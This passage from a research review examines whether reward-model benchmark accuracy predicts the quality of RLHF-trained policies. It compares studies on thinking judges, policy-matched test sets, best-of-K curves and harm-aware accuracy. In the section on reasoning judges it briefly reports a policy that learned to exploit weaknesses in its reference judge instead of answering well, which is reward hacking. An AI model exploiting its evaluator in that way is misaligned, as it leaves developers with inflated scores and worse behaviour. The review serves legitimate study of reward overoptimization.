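Two more of the 17 reward models trained weaker policies than expected from their benchmark scores. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork preference mix, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They scored 65.6 and 66.7 on the benchmark, higher than most of the nine successful reward models, but their policies scored only 58.5 and 57.0. Other Tulu-based reward models, trained on both Skywork and Tulu data, produced policies that scored about 60.

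Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because the Skywork data didn't match the prompts used in PPO. But the Tulu preference data also has 270,000 pairs, more than three times as many, and some of its responses come from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Skywork-only reward models may have struggled because they had seen fewer examples or none of the policy's own writing. The effect was also fairly small. After training, one of the two was only 1.0 point behind a reward model that had the same starting point and settings but learned from Tulu data.

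Testing on the policy's outputs would have given some warning here. The two Skywork-only reward models had lower best-of-16 results than eight of the nine successful reward models. The ninth successful model had the lowest result of all, 48.0, but still trained a policy that reached 60.2. A developer who relied on best-of-16 would therefore have rejected a good reward model along with the two weaker ones.

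*Chasing the Tail* tests the effect of the responses' source more directly. It trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts were the same, and GPT-4.1 labeled both sets. The reward model trained on the policy's responses produced a policy with a win rate of 26.8%, against 22.4% for the one trained on Gemini's. A reward model trained on both did best, at 30.7%, but brought no gain on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The researchers suspect that this reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's responses that GPT-4.1, which also judged the win rates, rates highly.

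Ivison and colleagues found that the prompts used to train the policy can matter as well. They tried prompts from UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts from various datasets, and prompts from GSM8K's training set. With the GSM8K prompts, the 70B reward models raised the policy's accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46% to as much as 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with either set of mathematics prompts than with the UltraFeedback prompts.

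But matching prompts don't explain the main result in that study, where PPO used UltraFeedback prompts and the reward models trained only on UltraFeedback produced better policies than those trained on a data mixture. When the team added prompts about mathematics and code, the UltraFeedback reward models still trained better policies, by 1.0 point at 13B and 1.3 points at 70B. The mixture's reward models should have coped better with the change, since their training data included other sources.

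### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model can reason in writing before it gives a verdict, which usually improves its accuracy on fixed pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used short stories to test whether this advantage carries over to training.

The reference judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers then used its labels on about 22,000 more pairs to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each size, they trained an answer-only judge, which outputs only a verdict, and a thinking judge, which reasons first. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judge did.

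The researchers then trained policies with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders, which reduces any bias toward the story it sees first. The researchers left a pair out of training if the two verdicts contradicted each other. Every ten steps, they saved new stories from the policy. The reference judge compared stories from all the runs, and the researchers used the results to give each version of each policy an Elo rating on a shared scale.

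| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy, peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. With a 4B policy and a 14B judge, the peaks were 1,719 for answer-only and 1,451 for thinking. With an 8B judge they were much closer, at 1,549 and 1,507. The highest peak, 1,736, came from an 8B policy and a 4B answer-only judge. In the one exception, the 0.6B policy reached 1,048 with the thinking judge and 1,013 with the answer-only judge. The average lead of 126 points means the reference judge would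 pick the answer-only policy's story about 67% of the time.

A policy's peak rating can be partly luck. In a separate set of ratings from the same study, one policy jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps, about as much as the average lead. Averaging each run's five best versions reduces this problem, and the policies trained with answer-only judges still led in seven settings, by 107 points on average. They also lost less between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for the policies trained with thinking judges.

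A smaller experiment compared versions of one 4B thinking judge, saved at different stages of its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. Because the two versions have the same format and training method, this result avoids some of the problems with comparing thinking and answer-only judges, but it comes from one series of runs.

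The mathematics of DPO shows how a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher. For a pair in which $y^+$ is really the better story, let

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge is right and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it is wrong. These differ by $\beta\Delta$, so a wrong verdict shifts the update by $\beta\nabla_\theta\Delta$. This shift is close to zero for two nearly identical stories but can be large for two very different ones, and if the judge repeats the same mistake on many pairs, the shifts add up. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a judge with many harmless errors scores lower than one with fewer but more damaging errors.

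A mismatch in the responses is another plausible cause. The judges were trained and tested for accuracy on human-written stories, but during policy training they compared stories written by a language model. The thinking judges may have learned reasoning that works only for the Reddit stories. The researchers raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because they can't check individual verdicts on the policies' stories from the surviving records.

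### How far to trust the reference judge

The two kinds of judge in this study differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they reason, and either difference could explain the result. The researchers trained the answer-only judges directly on the correct verdicts, but they trained the thinking judges with GRPO, which rewards correct verdicts and leaves the reasoning to the model. The study therefore does not establish that reasoning itself makes judges worse for training policies.

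The reference judge is an answer-only model from the same family. The answer-only judges may share more of its errors, which would raise their policies' ratings without making the stories better. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line, and few human readers would consider that good writing.

The researchers also used a larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated policies in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), which is compatible with no advantage.

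An experiment with a different reference judge had the opposite result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, as the reference. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores and then trained policies with those judges. Some of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, while others learned by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

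| Judge | Agreement with the reference on stored responses | Reference judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only, with grading criteria from the reference | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the reference's reasoning first | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Of the three judges, only the one with the lowest agreement trained policies that the reference judge rated higher and higher. But when the team read the best-rated policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the reference judge instead of answering well. GPT-4.1 also gave these outputs high scores on a public chat benchmark.

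In both studies, the reference judge preferred the policies trained with the judges most like it. The reference in the stories study was answer-only, and it preferred policies trained with answer-only judges. The other study used GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons, as the reference, and the judges that had copied its reasoning trained the policies it rated highest. This could happen if judges that resemble the reference share its weaknesses, and the policy learns to exploit them. Accuracy on stored responses didn't identify the judge whose policy would get the best ratings in either study. Neither study shows which judge produces the best policy by human standards.

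### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on who wrote the test responses. They compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge, using PPO. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but on independent evaluations the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

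Lai and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark scores and policy quality to judges that choose the right response for the wrong reasons. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A judge that picks the sympathetic response because of its bullet points has chosen correctly, but a policy trained with that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

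To measure this, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark label and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same deciding factor. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had a faulty explanation, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. The gap was also at least 17 points on the other two benchmarks. In a check of 53 examples, Gemini's decisions agreed well with human ones.

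The team then counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation also passed. Across seven judges, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The paper gives individual results for the other six judges, and the correlations can be recalculated without it:

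| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter score, seven judges | Stricter score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| LMArena's human preferences | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The stricter score still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but ordinary accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. Most of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one judge, which differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training as well as in the quality of its explanations. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy.

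A more controlled comparison better supports a role for explanations. Lai and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen3-8B on the same data. They rewarded one for every correct verdict, and the other only when its explanation also passed a check by GPT-OSS-120B. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on every benchmark, but the policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7 across eight evaluations, against 57.6 for the first. With judges trained from Qwen3-14B, the policy averages were 61.7 for the second judge and 59.4 for the first, but the second judge was also up to 4 points more accurate. The checks gave the second judge in each pair extra information from two stronger models, which may have improved its judgment in ways its explanations only partly reflect.

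Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its explanations worse. On HelpSteer3, it raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of faulty explanations from 40% to 47%. Something similar might have happened to the thinking judge in the stories study, whose later version was more accurate but trained a worse policy. In Lai and colleagues' own experiment, though, the 14B judge with the worse explanations trained a slightly better policy than the original Qwen3-14B did (59.4 against 59.1).

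Faulty reasons and mismatched responses may be the same failure. A judge can rely on bullet points when the better responses in a benchmark tend to have them, but this stops working once the policy adds them to everything, because they no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. If a judge's explanations reveal which cues it relies on, a developer could find the weakness using stored responses, without sampling from the policy. But a written explanation may not describe what decided the verdict, and Lai and colleagues didn't measure how accurate their judges were on the policy's outputs.

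Their result may also depend on the training method, which differs from ordinary RLHF. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with one from another model, STEP3-VL-10B, and the policy earned a reward only when the judge preferred its response. Any preference the judge had for one model's style would have directly affected the reward, just as it affects the judge's choice in a benchmark pair whose responses come from two different models.

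## Does drawing the test responses from the policy make a benchmark more predictive?

The evidence is mixed on whether testing reward models on the policy's outputs makes a benchmark more predictive. The reason to try it is that reward models are often at least 10 points less accurate on those outputs than on stored responses. Among Razin and colleagues' five trained reward models, the ones that were more accurate on the policy's outputs generally trained better policies. But Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly and found no consistent benefit, and Kim and colleagues recommend collecting responses from many different models instead.

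### Thirty-two answers from one model

LMArena's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes many responses to a prompt from the same model, as RLHF does and most benchmarks do not. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to benchmarks that force models to make errors, and they built part of PPE from errors that models made without being forced. They took questions from five test sets whose answers a program can check: MATH, MMLU Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP Plus (Python programming) and IFEval (instruction following). Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each received a separate random selection of questions and answered each question 32 times, and the program marked every answer right or wrong.

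The team then dropped most of the questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. At the low end, a right answer may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning, and at the high end the question is too easy. This left 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers.

PPE provides little information about the rare errors that heavy selection can make common. A flaw in 1% of a model's outputs usually won't appear in 32 answers, and if one answer has the flaw and the other 31 are correct, PPE's filter removes the question.

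A best-of-K curve shows how well a reward model chooses among the answers. For each K from 1 to 32, it gives the average correctness of the reward model's top choice from K randomly drawn answers:

$$\text{curve}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y \in S_K} r(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw, and $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that 8 of the 32 answers to a question are right. A perfect reward model's curve starts at 25% for K = 1, reaches 70% at K = 4 and ends at 100%. Another reward model ranks all the answers correctly except for one wrong answer, which it ranks first. This model is 96% accurate on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but its curve rises to 70% at K = 8, falls to 50% at K = 16 and ends at zero, because a draw of all 32 answers always includes the overrated one.

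Frick and colleagues summarize each curve by its highest point, its value at K = 32 and its average squared distance from perfect selection. On the programming questions, the curves for many reward models fell as K grew.

They also measured ordinary accuracy on five pairs of answers per question, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The nine reward models they later used for training averaged between 56% and 69% across the five subjects. A baseline that favors longer responses scored 46%. None of the nine was more than 59% accurate on the graduate-level science questions. InternLM2-7B was 44% accurate on the programming questions, which is worse than guessing. This fits Gui and colleagues' finding that using this reward model to select programs made the results worse.

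The other part of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The answers come from 20 models. On these votes, the length baseline was 59.8% accurate, higher than three of the nine reward models.

### Votes on nine trained policies

To find out which measurements predict training results, Frick and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each of the nine reward models. Before training, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them all. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred response, and a response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The team trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the nine trained policies and three unmodified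 models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on same-model pairs | Trained policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
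| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor. Among the same-model tests, mathematics predicted best, and AUROC predicted better than the measures from the best-of-K curves. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. But the team chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and RewardBench may still be useful for rejecting poor reward models even if it can't rank its top scorers.

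The published scores are enough to recalculate some of the correlations. The two Athene reward models stand out in the table, so it is worth checking how the correlations change without them.

| Test | Correlation with Arena score, nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on same-model pairs, all subjects | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
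| Accuracy on same-model pairs, MATH only | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with voters' ranking of the 20 models | −0.05 | −0.62 |

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the first three rows don't show that either part of PPE predicts better than the other. Without the Athene models, neither overall accuracy predicts much.

The human votes also had an advantage unrelated to which models wrote the responses. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the votes, and Arena visitors judged the trained policies. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for response style, the correlations for the human votes fell slightly, while those for the same-model pairs didn't change.

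The last row is more informative about benchmarks that mix responses from different models. It compares the voters' ranking of the 20 models with the ranking produced by each reward model's choices. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's ranking nearly matched the voters', with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it did not improve. It could tell strong models from weak ones without reliably telling a good response from a bad one. A reward model can score well on pairs like RewardBench's Llama and Guanaco comparisons just by telling which model is stronger, but when one policy writes all the responses, it has to tell which response is better.

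PPE provides only limited evidence about the policy's own outputs. Its 32-answer sets come from four models, none of which is the policy in the experiment, although Llama 3 8B Instruct is a close relative. The training also tested less drift than PPO would, because the reward model scored only responses that the policy wrote before training. In that respect, the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to a long PPO run.

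### A direct test with ten reward models

Wen and colleagues compared the policy's own responses with responses from other sources. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, but reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They then used each model in turn as the reference and the other nine as imperfect substitutes for it. This gave 90 combinations of reference and substitute without any human labelling.

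The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. The team optimized it against each reward model with best-of-n, using n = 1,280, and with PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success with what they call the normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J(\pi_G) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$J$ is a policy's average reference reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the imperfect reward model, and $\pi_G$ is the policy optimized in the same way against the reference itself. If the starting policy averages 1.0, $\pi_G$ reaches 3.0 and $\pi$ reaches 2.5, the ratio is $(2.5 - 1.0)/(3.0 - 1.0) = 0.75$. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative ratio means that optimizing against the reward model made the policy worse.

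The prompts came from RewardBench. The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench's original responses and on new sets, each written by a single model. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and the normalized drop ratio.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
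| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation of the five under best-of-n and the highest under PPO. The lead under PPO is too small to rely on, because it is only 0.038 over RewardBench's responses, and the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.047 when the team redrew the policy's responses 64 times.

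PPO adds more uncertainty. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty with the same reward models. The correlation was 0.669 with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and 0.484 with no penalty. The main experiment, also without a penalty, had given 0.610. Given this variation, differences of a few hundredths between sources of responses mean little.

### Quality rank, prompts and number of responses

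Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. They ranked several responses to each prompt by reference reward, then built test sets by taking the better and worse responses from chosen parts of that ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the better response came from the middle and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted results best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle.

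They attribute the difference to how hard each method optimizes. PPO without a penalty can push the policy's outputs well up the quality scale, so the reward model has to score good responses accurately. Best-of-1,280 moves the policy by at most 6.2 nats. This may also explain why responses from Vicuna, probably the weakest of the four models, gave the highest correlation under best-of-n and the lowest under PPO.

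For a developer using PPO, this is a reason not to sample pairs at random from the starting policy. Most of those pairs will contain two ordinary responses, but the comparisons that matter later in training involve responses that the starting policy rarely produces. Taking the best of many samples is one way to get responses closer to those.

Matching the prompts sometimes made a larger difference than matching the responses. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n result on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. But under PPO, mathematics accuracy was the worst predictor of the mathematics result, with a correlation of 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO, which best-of-n avoids because it handles each prompt separately.

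Using more responses per prompt also helped. Going from two to five raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Part of this gain comes from having more data, since five responses make ten pairs rather than one. With the total number of responses held fixed, adding responses per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts. With the number of simulated human comparisons held fixed, the advantage remained for best-of-n but was negligible for PPO.

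### Wrong answers from many models

The comparison of human-written and rewritten solutions was one part of a larger study, in which Kim and colleagues tested 16 ways of building a mathematics benchmark. They judged each design by how well its scores tracked overoptimization in 14 public reward models. To measure this, they plotted the share of correct answers under best-of-n against the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to two such curves, $f$ for selection by the reference and $g$ for selection by the reward model, and calculated

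$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d},$$

where $k$ is the end of the measured range. A perfect reward model has $\gamma = 0$. With the math model MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy and correct answers as the reference, the 14 reward models ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ each design explained. "Various models" means a random selection from a pool of about a dozen.

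| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | What counts as success | MetaMATH policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, from various models | The correct one scores higher | 82% | 60% |
| 1 | 3, from various models | The correct one beats all three | 92% | 74% |
| 1 | 9, from various models | The correct one beats all nine | 94% | 80% |
| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Every correct one beats every wrong one | 94% | 84% |
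| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | Average over the nine pairs | 89% | 71% |
| 1 | 3 versions of one GPT-4o solution | The correct one beats all three | 21% | 7% |

Three wrong solutions from different models were far more useful than one wrong solution rewritten in three styles. A reward model that catches an error in one version will probably catch it in the others, so the extra versions reveal little about its other weaknesses.

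Some of the strict scoring rules' success follows from how $\gamma$ is calculated, which is from best-of-n results. A reward model that scores the one correct solution above nine wrong ones has already succeeded at best-of-10 on those ten solutions. Kim and colleagues found that strict accuracy tracked PPO results less closely than it tracked best-of-n results. They attribute this to PPO needing a steady training signal more than a perfect ranking.

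The mixture was more predictive than wrong solutions from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen1.5 7B, Mixtral 8x7B or DeepSeek-V2-Lite alone. With wrong solutions from either Mixtral or DeepSeek, accuracy explained 70% to 75% of the variation for the MetaMATH policy and about 55% for the Llama policy. A second random draw from the pool gave almost the same results as the first. But none of the four models was the policy, so these results don't show whether the mixture is more predictive than the policy's own errors.

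Kim and colleagues also warn against tuning a benchmark to track overoptimization as closely as possible. Designs that tracked $\gamma$ more closely generally predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design that explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law and recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as a design target.

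The advice is sensible because $\gamma$ depends on the policy and the optimization method, but the evidence for an actual decline is weak. The team could run PPO on the MetaMATH policy with only ten of the reward models, and those policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 test problems. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so sampling noise could easily account for the difference between 83% and 74%. Best-of-64 separated the reward models much more clearly, with results from 26.2% to 56.2%.

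Outside mathematics, the diverse design also predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did, in both programming and safety. The team collected three good and three bad responses per prompt from various models and compared nine reward models' scores with their best-of-16 results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with those results.

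### Errors that do no harm to a particular policy

Even when the test responses come from the policy, accuracy counts every misranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on the policy, and that some errors speed up training.

Their argument starts from a simplified policy with one adjustable logit per response, similar to the one Razin and colleagues analyzed. Training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, where $V$ is the policy's current average score. The logit rises only if the response scores above the average, and it rises quickly only if the policy already produces that response often.

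Two kinds of error are therefore usually harmless. If a reward model gives a bad response the wrong score, but the score is still below the policy's average score, training will still make the response less likely. And if the policy almost never writes a response, a wrong score for it has almost no effect over a limited amount of training. Shang and colleagues prove that the second result holds even with exact gradients, so it doesn't depend on the response never being sampled.

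The triangle question can illustrate a helpful error. Suppose that the policy gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the isosceles answer 30% of the time and the obtuse answer 69% of the time, and that the reference rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, for an average of −0.44. Training on the reference reward itself raises the logit of the correct answer at a rate of 0.014 and that of the isosceles answer at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy comes to give the isosceles answer nearly every time, which brings its average reward close to 0.8. The correct answer then has both a small advantage and a small probability, so progress toward it becomes very slow.

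Now suppose that a reward model wrongly gives the isosceles answer −1 as well. The average falls to −0.98, and only the correct answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that a mistake like this can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that responses share no features. In a language model, learning to write the isosceles answer might also make the correct one more likely, and the researchers show that the trap need not occur when the two responses are similar in this way.

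They saw the same thing when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. In some cases, though, the model learned both instructions quickly with half credit and failed to learn them without it.

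### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use the theory to adjust accuracy for a particular policy. For each prompt, they sample responses from the policy and calculate the reward model's average score for them, $\bar V(x)$. A test item has one better response $y^+$ and one or more worse ones $y_k^-$. The reward model passes if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}.$$

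Ordinary accuracy uses the same condition without $\bar V(x)$. Harm-aware accuracy therefore does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every worse response scores below the policy's average.

In the original triangle example, the starting policy's answers scored 1.52 on average. Suppose a benchmark item pairs an oddly worded correct answer that scores 0.3 with the wrong answer, "obtuse", that scores 0.5. The reward model has misranked them, but both score below the average, so training would discourage both and the item passes. If the wrong answer had scored 1.6, training would encourage it and the item would fail.

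This method needs samples from the policy but no labels for them, so it costs much less than a test set made of the policy's own responses. But a reward model that gives the policy's style a large bonus will score most benchmark responses below the policy's average, so it will pass nearly every item, however badly it ranks the responses.

To test the measure, the team trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback, and ran every combination three times. The policies were Llama 3.2 Instruct 1B and 3B, OLMo 2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The team then compared the gain in reward under ArmoRM, the reference reward model, with each training reward model's accuracy on stored UltraFeedback responses.

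Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave a gain closer to the best available than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero, so harm-aware accuracy is not yet a good predictor of the gain.

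Accuracy on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 predicted the gains markedly less well than accuracy on the UltraFeedback examples. The UltraFeedback examples shared their prompts with the training run, but models other than the policy wrote the responses in both test sets. Matching the prompts seems to have helped even without matching the responses, as in Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results, though the two test sets also differ in other ways.

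Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test responses that the policy was likely to write. This takes little compute and is meant to make the stored responses resemble the policy's outputs, but it brought no consistent benefit. However, it is a weak test of the idea, because the team kept the weights manageable by using the average probability per token. If each token in a long response is twice as probable as each token in another response of the same length, the first response gets only twice the weight, although the policy is vastly more likely to write it.

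### Why the studies disagree

Only some of these experiments tested the policy's own responses, and the studies chose very different sets of reward models.

| Study | How the reward models differed | Optimization | Tested labelled responses from the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Share of training pairs written by the policy | RLOO | Yes, and they predicted better |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of reversed labels | Best-of-1,280; PPO without a penalty | Yes, with no consistent benefit |
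| Frick and colleagues | Nine public reward models | DPO on the starting policy's responses | No, single-model sets came from other models |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 public reward models | Best-of-n; PPO | No, single-model sets came from other models |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public reward models | RLOO | No, they used unlabelled samples to set a threshold |

The choice of reward models can explain much of the disagreement between Razin and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. Reversing labels makes a reward model noisier, probably on any set of responses. In the simple model where a score is true quality plus normally distributed noise, a noisier reward model is less accurate on every set, so all sets rank the reward models in the same order. The best test set is then the one that measures the differences most precisely.

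Reward models are easier to tell apart on responses that vary widely in quality. With 2,733 pairs, one for each of Wen and colleagues' prompts, the accuracy gap between the two invented reward models with noise of 1 and 1.5 is about 5.6 standard errors on responses from varied models but only 3.5 on one policy's responses. This could be why RewardBench's original responses did better under best-of-n.

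Razin and colleagues' reward models differed in how much of the policy's output their training data included, so they ranked differently on the two test sets, and only one ranking could match the training results. Drawing test responses from the policy helps when the candidate reward models differ in this way. Public reward models vary in their training data and base models as well as in general quality, so a developer choosing among them is probably in a situation between those of the two experiments.

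The two studies also used different policies. Razin and colleagues' main policy, Pythia-2.8B, is much weaker than most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is closer in ability to many of the models behind RewardBench, so there was less mismatch between the benchmark's responses and the policy's for new samples to correct.

Drift, the change in the policy's outputs during training, is a less convincing explanation. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so a test on the policy's own responses should have its biggest advantage there, while PPO without a penalty should soon make the test outdated. Wen and colleagues instead found a larger advantage under PPO than under best-of-n, although the differences under PPO were within the noise. Drift can still make a test on the starting policy's outputs less predictive. The Llama-based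 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested chose the best responses from their starting policy, yet some of the weakest policies were trained with them, although drift is only one possible cause.

All the policies in these five studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A benchmark builder can find many other models at least as capable as these, and a mixture of those models' responses may well include most of the errors the policy makes. If the policy is stronger than every model available to the builder, no such mixture exists, and these experiments provide no evidence on how well a benchmark of weaker models' responses would predict the results.

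## How is a policy-matched test set built and kept up to date?

A policy-matched test set takes its prompts and responses from the training run that will use the reward model. Developers have published very few. The closest public template is Preference Proxy Evaluations, because Frick and colleagues released the code and explain how to repeat the procedure with any test whose answers a program can check. Even researchers who retrain reward models on a policy's latest outputs tend to test them on fixed benchmarks. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses RewardBench, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six public benchmarks. A developer who wants a matched set therefore has to combine steps from several studies, and there is little evidence on how well the combination works.

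Suppose a team is about to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. Most of its training prompts are mathematics and science problems with known answers, and the rest ask for explanations. The team has three candidate reward models:

- Model A is a public checkpoint with the highest RewardBench 2 score of the three.
- Model B uses A's training data and method, but the team trained it from the policy's own starting checkpoint.
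- Model C is a judge with 27 billion parameters that gives the probability that a response is good.

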